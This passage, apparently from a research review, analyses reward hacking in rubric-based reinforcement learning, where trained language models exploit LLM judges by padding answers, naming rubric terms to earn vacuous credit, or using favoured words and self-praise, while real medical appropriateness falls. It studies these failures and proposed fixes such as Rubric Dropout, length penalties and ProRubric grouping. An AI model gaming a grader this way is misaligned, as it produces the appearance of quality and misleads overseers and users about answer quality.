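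In six of the eight runs, the feature spread while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. In the other two, the feature was probably so rare in the policy's answers that training seldom had a chance to reinforce it. On the instruction-following prompts, the policy began exploiting the favoured words around step 116 but self-praise only around step 478. Early in training, successful answers were slightly more likely than others to contain the favoured words and less likely to contain self-praise, so ordinary progress on the task spread the favoured words and held back self-praise.

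Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was very large, since Wang and colleagues counted any answer with an ordinary score above 0.5 as a success. The experiment shows how a policy comes to exploit a judge, but not how often policies exploit the biases judges already have.

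### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges without planted biases. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers against the same rubrics but took no part in training. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

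In the medical run with the weak judge, the training reward rose until the end or close to it. The reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. The HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and ended at 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a quarter, but its scores give 19%.) With the strong judge, the training and panel rewards rose together, and HealthBench ended at 0.316, close to its peak.

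Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly started to pass. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. In medicine, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

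A rising share doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is making more mistakes. Suppose the weak judge newly passes 60 criteria correctly and 40 wrongly between two checkpoints, a share of 40%. If the policy later improves more slowly and newly meets only 20 criteria, another 40 wrong passes would make the share 67%. Some of the 40 could also be random, since a verdict that flips from fail to pass by chance counts as new. The falling panel reward and HealthBench score are therefore clearer evidence that training with the weak judge went wrong.

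The strong judge's 15–21% is also hard to interpret because the panel may be no more accurate than the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 out of 100, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, and the panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5. If the strong judge and the panel are about equally accurate, some of the criteria that the panel rejected may have been met.

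Language models sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge passed an answer that met only part of a criterion with several parts, despite instructions to fail such answers. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or stated without the required support. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting up criteria with several parts could prevent some of these mistakes, though each part would then need its own weight.

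Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. However, the check's ideal is an answer written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

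### Judging with and without the rubric

To look for gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the final one trained by the strong judge. When the panel graded with the rubrics, the trained model won on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

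| | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These changes are themselves differences between averaged ordinal ratings. There is no evidence that a point means the same on both scales, so we can't conclude that conciseness fell almost three times as much as completeness rose. Even on one scale, the steps can be uneven. For factual correctness, a 7 meant no errors, a 5 meant one or two, a 3 meant three or four, and a 1 meant five or more. A fall from 3 to 1 could therefore reflect one more error or twenty more.

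The win rates largely avoid this problem, because they use only which answer scored higher on each prompt. The comparison without the rubrics still depends slightly on spacing, because each judge rated every pair in both orders and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The 85.8% figure still depends on the rubric's weights.

More seriously, the judges without the rubrics still had detailed instructions. The researchers told them to score a response with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The judges also rated five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, before giving an overall score. The 78.4% may therefore partly reflect these instructions, and no physicians compared the answers.

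The reversal was weaker on HealthBench prompts. Among the 718 prompts that had a clear winner both with and without the rubrics, the trained model won 68% when judged with them and 43% when judged without them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in medicine with a different policy, but not in writing, where two judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained policy's work.

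### More reward for content than for avoiding faults

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are lopsided because it is easy to list the facts, warnings and formatting a good answer should contain, but hard to list every way an answer could be misleading, bloated or wrong. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about faults had 8.6%. The fault criteria had positive weights, so an answer earned points for avoiding a fault.

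During training, the share of weight earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on criteria for including something and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on fault criteria. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Pass/fail scoring could make the imbalance worse. Suppose one more sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a new criterion worth 3% of the weight, and a 10% chance of containing an error. If another criterion, worth 3.6%, requires the answer to contain no errors, adding the sentence to an error-free answer lowers the expected reward by 0.06 percentage points. But an answer that already contains an error has already failed that criterion, so adding the sentence raises the expected reward by 0.30 points. The original model earned only 36% of the weight on criteria that check correctness, so many of its answers probably already contained errors.

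The extra errors may come mostly from the extra length. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt over the course of training and found that success on the content criteria correlated at 0.44 with the number of factual claims, 0.20 with the number of incorrect claims, and about zero with the proportion of claims that were incorrect. The factual correctness scale counts errors, so a longer answer with the same proportion of errors gets a lower rating. More false claims can still do more harm, but the lower rating doesn't show that each claim became more likely to be wrong.

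Mahmoud and colleagues describe all of this evidence as correlational. They didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria, and they trained only once with each setup. HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced (76.1% for content and 22.5% for faults), and the reversal was weaker there, but the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics, which could also explain the difference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead blames the summing itself.

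Rubric training can also make answers shorter. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the average medical answer shrank from 683 tokens to 425 after training on human-written rubrics and to 364 with the paper's own method. The paper cautions that short answers can still exploit a rubric.

One response is to add criteria for particular faults, as He and colleagues did with their vetoes against misleading claims and cut-off responses. *RubricArmor* (2026) goes further and repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Both approaches help only with faults that a person or model has looked for.

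### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) tries to make the judge harder to exploit by ignoring a random share of a prompt's criteria at each training step, while keeping at least three. The same remaining criteria apply to every answer in a GRPO group, so the rewards stay comparable.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on benchmarks outside the training data. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

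| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks differ much less than the later scores, so a developer who can occasionally check scores with a better judge would get most of dropout's benefit by stopping training early.

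The gains in medicine may be partly chance. Yang and colleagues ran one medical setup twice, using the 4-billion-parameter model and dropping half the criteria. The two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 in the later steps. The run without dropout averaged 23.2, so only one of the two showed a gain, of about three points. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, though it comes from a single pair of runs.

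Yang and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Suppose one answer leads its group by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by two points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first lead and 1 for the second. The training signal is therefore noisier for answers that depend on one criterion. That may discourage shortcuts, but it would equally affect an answer that leads because it gets the dose right. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting critical criteria from dropout, but they didn't test this.

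Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria check the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A second version, Block Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. The 2.8-point gain came from the setup with repeated runs, and averaging both runs of each version reduces it to about 0.9 points.

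Concentrating the reward lowered scores instead. POW3R, which shifts weight toward criteria that currently separate the policy's answers, averaged 27.0 in the later medical steps, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues used a version without the original's smoothing over time, so their result does not directly contradict the gains that Tyagi and colleagues reported. But it is consistent with the concern that verdicts sometimes differ because the judge made a mistake.

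Rubric Dropout therefore addresses wrong verdicts. It can't penalize a fault that the rubric never mentions. It also leaves the criteria's relative weights the same on average, so easily earned points can still make up for missing key advice. The experiments couldn't have detected an improvement on either problem, because the stronger judge also summed rubric scores.

### Adjusting scores for length

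HealthBench Professional introduced a correction for one fault that rubrics often miss. As *KMed-31B Technical Report* describes it, the adjusted score is

s − c(ℓ − 2000)

where s is the original score, usually between 0 and 1, and ℓ is the answer's length in characters. The constant c is 0.0000294, so on a 100-point scale an answer loses one point for every 340 characters above 2,000 and gains one for every 340 below. An answer of 5,778 characters, the average for Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model, would lose about 11 points.

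The adjustment can change which model ranks first. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6-sol 67.9 to 62.4 before adjustment but trailed it 57.8 to 59.1 afterwards. *MeditronFO* (2026) applied the same rate to a family of medical models that write longer answers than the models they started from. This removed about half of their gains on the full HealthBench set and turned two models' results into significant losses.

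In effect, the adjustment adds a missing criterion for concision. It also reduces the gain from easy points, because collecting them adds length. But the rule is still compensatory. Meeting a criterion worth 3% of the points raises the adjusted score if it takes fewer than about 1,020 characters, whether or not the reader needs the addition. The adjustment penalizes a false sentence no more than a true one of the same length, and it doesn't correct a judge's wrong verdicts.

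The right rate is also unclear. The version for HealthBench Hard uses a rate of one point per 128 characters, nearly three times as high. At that rate, an empty answer that neither earned nor lost points would score 15.7, not far below the 18.5 of Gemma-4-31B-IT, the model KMed-31B was trained from. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated a rate by asking two models for concise, normal and detailed answers. Scores rose by about one point per 174 characters, but the detailed answers also contained more content, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of length.

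In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Yet one model's answers were more than twice as long as another's, and their average scores were almost the same (0.868 for the longer answers and 0.875 for the shorter). The judges seemed to reward answers for covering more criteria, not for their length. A length penalty can therefore penalize useful content as well as padding.

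Developers can respond to the length penalty without retraining a model. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) tests a medical system on HealthBench Professional, and the system's final step aims for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, with a limit of 4,000. The penalty would affect what a policy learns only if a developer included it in the training reward. In GRPO, the 2,000-character reference point would then cancel out, and only differences in length within the group would matter.

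Shortening a trained policy's answers may not be enough to improve them, because removing padding doesn't restore any key advice they have lost. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that cutting a trained policy's answers by 42% left their scores on separate physician-written criteria about the same.

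## Experiments that change only the aggregation

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline of their trained policy to faults that the rubric left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes a similar decline to the weighted sum. These explanations suggest different fixes, either adding criteria or changing the formula. To find out which explanation matters, the second paper kept the criteria and changed how the reward combined them.

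### Higher coverage, worse answers

The main experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, a collection of machine-written rubrics with roughly 30 criteria each. Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the trained model afterwards on HealthBench, using two sets of physician-written criteria.

Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on criteria specific to each conversation. The researchers use it as a stand-in for the training reward because both rely on the same kind of criteria. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, of which about two apply to a typical conversation. These check whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Neither set of criteria appeared in training.

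Under the weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These are averages of three training runs, and appropriateness fell in all three. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In repeats of the 4B runs, tested every 50 steps, more than 60% of the fall had happened by step 50.

The average answer also grew from 3,000 characters to 11,700. In one HealthBench case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria. One of them is that a referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

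### A fixed rate for every criterion

The researchers explain the fall by what each criterion is worth to the policy. If pᵢ is the chance that an answer meets criterion i and W is the total weight, the expected reward under a sum is

E[R] = Σ wᵢpᵢ / W

Raising pᵢ therefore raises the expected reward at the rate wᵢ/W, however hard the criterion is to meet. Correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care may earn the same reward as reminding them to drink water. A small model can't reliably do the clinical reasoning that the first requires, but it can easily add the reminder, so training makes the reminders more frequent.

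This explains why a policy would pick up easy points first, but not why it would get worse at the important decisions, since those also earn points at the same rate as before. It would get worse at them only if collecting easy points did some harm that the reward leaves out, such as making the referral hard to find among other advice. The argument against the sum therefore depends on a gap in the rubric.

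The edits to the untrained model's answers, described in the last section, fit the argument, since naming an item raised the score far more than deleting the key advice lowered it. If the two effects add, replacing an answer's main recommendation with a stray medical term raises its score by about six points. Naming only the general topic did not raise the score, so the extra points came from specific terms.

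Some of the reward an answer gains by merely naming an item may come from judge error. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases in which a judge passes a generic statement that omits the information or action the criterion requires. In GRPO, that answer gets at least as large an advantage as one that meets the criterion. If a criterion requires an explanation of whiplash and the judge passes an answer that only mentions the word, the error is in the judging rather than in the criterion or the sum.

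### What grouping changes

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, in which a language model sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation. The model does this once for each prompt, before training. It rewrites each group as a single description ending in a failure clause, which names something that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. A response passes a group only if it meets every requirement in the description, and it then earns the combined weight of the group's criteria.

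One prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233, which ProRubric divides among four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

If the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, group k passes with a probability equal to the product of its criteria's probabilities. With Wₖ for the group's weight, raising pᵢ now raises the expected reward at the rate

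(Wₖ / W) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group)

This is higher than the old rate of wᵢ/W only if the chance that all the other criteria hold exceeds criterion i's share of the group's weight. In a group of eight equally weighted criteria, that share is one-eighth. If the policy meets each of the other seven 60% of the time, the new rate is about a fifth of the old one. If it meets them 90% of the time, the new rate is nearly four times the old one. The two rates are equal at about 74%. Grouping therefore reduces the reward for meeting an isolated easy criterion and increases the reward for meeting the last unmet criterion in a nearly complete group.

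The researchers made the same edits under the other rewards. "Grouped, same wording" uses ProRubric's groups but leaves every criterion unchanged and adds no failure clauses. "One overall score" is the 1-to-10 rating that Gunjal and colleagues compared with the sum.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped, same wording | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
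| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

All three alternatives remove most of the gain from naming an item, but none of them heavily penalizes deleting the key advice. For the grouped rewards, this may be because most groups fail anyway. If a policy meets each of eight criteria 80% of the time, the whole group passes only 17% of the time, and removing something from a group that has already failed doesn't lower the reward. But the overall score, which has no groups, hardly moved either, so the judge may have found the advice elsewhere in the answer or overlooked its absence.

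### Training on the same criteria

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with each reward, three times each:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with graded credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
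| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of those points, and using the overall score recovered 10.7. Coverage also rose, so these policies didn't become more appropriate by learning less. The 8B results were similar, with 29.5 for the sum, 47.6 for the overall score and 45.8 for ProRubric. An incomplete rubric alone can't explain these differences, because all the policies trained on the same criteria, although ProRubric reworded them.

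However, the experiment changed more than the formula. The judge gave one verdict per group of criteria, instead of a separate verdict on each criterion to be multiplied together. A judge that reads eight criteria at once may notice that an answer only mentions names, or it may pass a group when one criterion is unmet. Either would change the reward for reasons that the derivation above leaves out.

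*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* better isolates the effect of the formula, since all of its rules start from the same kind of separate criterion scores. Its soft rule for prerequisites beat the plain sum on its own. Adding the rule to three existing rubric-training methods, each tested with two policies, raised average scores by about 5.5 to 6.5 points in all six cases. These scores also come from rubrics, so they aren't evidence about appropriateness, but they show that the formula alone can change what a policy learns.

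The developers of KMed-31B compared the sum with an overall score at a larger scale. In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, they trained a 31-billion-parameter medical model for 200 steps with each reward:

| | HealthBench Hard | Adjusted for length | HealthBench Professional | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.19 | 3.82 | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| One overall score | 50.50 | 31.94 | 64.07 | 53.45 |

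The sum beat the overall score on raw scores but lost badly after the length adjustment, because its answers were about twice as long. The overall score would still win with a smaller length penalty, as long as the penalty was above about 17% of the official rate on HealthBench Hard or 32% on HealthBench Professional.

By the end of training, the policy trained on the sum met 89.6% of the positive criteria in its training rubrics, compared with 72.9% for the policy trained on the overall score. The developers suggest that an overall score stops rising once another detail no longer changes the judge's impression, while a sum rises with each additional criterion met. They chose the overall score for their final model. The comparison seems to rest on one training run per method, and adjusting for length can't show whether the shorter answers contained better clinical decisions.

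Changing the aggregation matters much less when nobody trains on the result. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and used four weighting schemes, some flat and some hierarchical, to pick the better of two answers. Accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another. They didn't test a rule that requires several criteria to be met at once, such as a veto, which could have changed more of the choices. But the small range fits the earlier point that weightings that agree on existing answers can disagree on the answers that training produces.

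### Shorter answers, new weights and less drift

The researchers also kept the sum and changed other things, to test whether the aggregation was responsible. Halving the maximum answer length during training cut the average answer to 6,800 characters, but appropriateness only reached 27.1. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters and scored almost ten points higher, so length alone can't explain the difference. But even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment doesn't show what the sum would do if answers stayed at the untrained model's length.

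Reweighting didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and gave criteria about needless tests a small negative weight. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than with the ordinary sum.

This was a moderate change. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of the total number. If all the weights had started out equal, tripling the critical ones would have raised their share of the positive weight to about 38%, so a policy could still make up for a missed critical criterion with easier points. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when one critical criterion outweighs all the others combined, which is necessary for a sum to act as a veto.

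A penalty for drifting from the original model did restore appropriateness, but mostly by preventing the policy from learning:

| Penalty coefficient β | Sum: appropriateness | Sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

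With the sum, the two smaller penalties removed most of the coverage gain and left appropriateness near its lowest level. With a penalty of 0.04, both policies were close to the untrained model. ProRubric with a penalty of 0.01 looks like a better compromise than either extreme because it kept nearly half of the coverage gain and lost only 6.1 points of appropriateness.

The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would lead the sum by at least 10 points at 0.005 and at least 5 at 0.04. It led by 11.1 points at 0.005 but only 4.3 at 0.04. They now limit their claim to policies that are still learning, and they say they chose this limit after seeing the results.

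One more control counts against every reward in the table. The researchers fine-tuned the same model to imitate answers released with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. This policy scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric's HealthBench coverage. It lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, where ProRubric lost almost nothing. The imitation result shows that a model of this size can improve on both coverage and appropriateness, although the researchers describe the untrained model's lead over ProRubric as a trade-off between the two. Using rubric scores to choose among six answers also seems to have been much safer than training against them for 300 steps.

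### Strict grouping is not clearly the best rule

ProRubric with graded credit gives each group a score from 0 to 3 instead of a pass or fail. It did as well as the strict version, and so did the overall score, which doesn't require any criteria to be met together. The experiments are therefore evidence against scoring every criterion separately and adding the scores, but they don't show that a group should fail when one of its criteria does.

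Putting all the criteria into a single group also gave about the same appropriateness, but it weakened the training signal, because in about two-thirds of the GRPO groups every answer received the same reward.

ProRubric is also still a weighted sum of groups. Suppose one answer to the car accident prompt passes every group except the one for recognizing the emergency. It scores 174/233, or 0.75. Another answer tells the user to get urgent care and passes every group except the one for possible causes. It scores 115/233, or 0.49. The answer that fails to recognize the emergency gets the higher reward, which is the kind of trade-off the method was meant to prevent. A veto on the emergency group would fix this example, but the researchers didn't test one.

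This may partly explain why ProRubric's appropriateness stayed 17 points below the untrained model's. Adding material still helps an answer pass more groups, and ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the comparison in three other domains. There they scored appropriateness with four general criteria, because consensus criteria exist only for medicine. An answer should deal with the main request first, suit the user's situation, leave out unhelpful or repeated material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change from the untrained model, then how two edits changed the summed reward before training.

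| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Name an item | Add unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Summing the scores again seems to be the problem in dialogue. Grouping the original criteria recovered the whole loss in the one run the researchers tested, and using the overall score recovered most of it in three runs.

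In science, by contrast, grouping the original criteria recovered only 2.6 points and the overall score averaged 1.8, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Science criteria tend to require an actual derivation, so just mentioning a name earns nothing, and 195 of 300 such edits left the reward unchanged. Rewriting the criteria one at a time didn't help much either. ProRubric's improvement needed both new groups and new wording, so it can't be attributed to aggregation alone.

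The results for writing contradict the simple version of the argument. Adding unrequested material to writing responses raised the summed reward almost as much as in medicine, and it lowered the score on the criterion about unhelpful and repeated material more than in any other domain. Based on this edit test, one would expect training on the sum to make writing less appropriate, but appropriateness rose by 16 points. The researchers don't explain the rise. The untrained model's starting score was lower in writing than in the other three domains, so there may have been more room for ordinary improvement.

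Four domains also can't show whether the task or the rubric makes the difference. Science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while the others had 27 to 32 with positive weights. ProRubric isn't the better choice when breadth is the goal. It scored 61.1 on ResearchQA, which rewards thorough coverage of the scientific literature, while the sum scored 62.9.

### A language model scores appropriateness

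Physicians wrote the consensus criteria, but no physician judged the trained policies' answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians on these criteria with an F1 of 0.62, close to the average of 0.65 between physicians. On complex responses, the figures fall to 0.45 and 0.57, and long answers from a trained policy may well be complex.

How far appropriateness fell for the policy trained on the sum depends on the judge. The drop was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna, and 8.2 with Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge. All three judges scored this policy below those trained on the grouped versions and on the overall score. The direction of the result is therefore more convincing than its exact size.

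Doubao-lite's smaller figure also suggests that the policy had learned to satisfy that family of judges. On the untrained model's answers, Doubao-lite passed but DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 27.5% of the consensus criteria. After training on the sum, that share rose to about 45%. So some of the loss could come from wrong verdicts during training, which a better judge might have prevented even with the same sum.

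Two judges that saw no rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric improved on the untrained model in medicine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to ProRubric's policy in 33% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%. Both usually preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on the sum, in 66% and 94% of decided pairs respectively.

In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs, although it had scored that policy lower on appropriateness. The trained answers were more complete and more repetitive. The appropriateness score gives repetition a quarter of the weight and completeness none, whereas the overall comparison let completeness make up for repetition. Whether training made these answers worse therefore depends on how one combines the criteria.

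### The sum or the missing criteria?

The researchers ran one experiment that bears directly on the rival explanation. They added a single criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It received between a sixth and a third of the total weight. Appropriateness rose under every rule:

| | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
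|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding one criterion under the plain sum recovered 8.2 points, nearly as many as grouping the original criteria did, and didn't reduce coverage. Changing the aggregation still adds 9 or 10 points once the criterion is there, so the two remedies work together.

The new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the consensus criteria, so some of the gain may come from training on something close to the test. It also mainly penalizes padding. The judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. The failure rate rose to 82% after the researchers inserted extra rubric terms, but only to 57% after they deleted the key sentence.

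*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives more evidence that missing criteria matter. Its method compares pairs of answers during training and adds criteria for errors or strengths that the rubric did not cover. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone, on benchmarks including Arena-Hard and the science exam GPQA.

Missing criteria and the sum each explain results that the other can't. Combining the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the loss in medicine, which suggests that the sum was part of the problem. Missing criteria seem to be part of it too, because adding a criterion to the sum helped so much and the grouped policies stayed so far below the untrained model. The needless high-risk test is the clearest case of a missing criterion, because nothing in the rubric penalized it until ProRubric's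 failure clauses did.

The two problems also make each other worse, because a sum rewards an answer for each extra item and an incomplete rubric doesn't penalize the clutter. Grouping lowers the reward for extra items, and the added criterion penalizes the clutter. Completing the rubric wouldn't make the sum safe by itself, though, because easy points could still make up for missing urgent advice.

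Mahmoud and colleagues couldn't have detected the effect of summing because they trained all of their policies on a summed reward. They also took their rubrics from RubricHub, as ProRubric did for medicine, so the heavy weight on including content probably affected both sets of experiments. A better test would train policies on rubrics with many more criteria about faults, once with a sum and once with grouping, and have physicians compare the answers.
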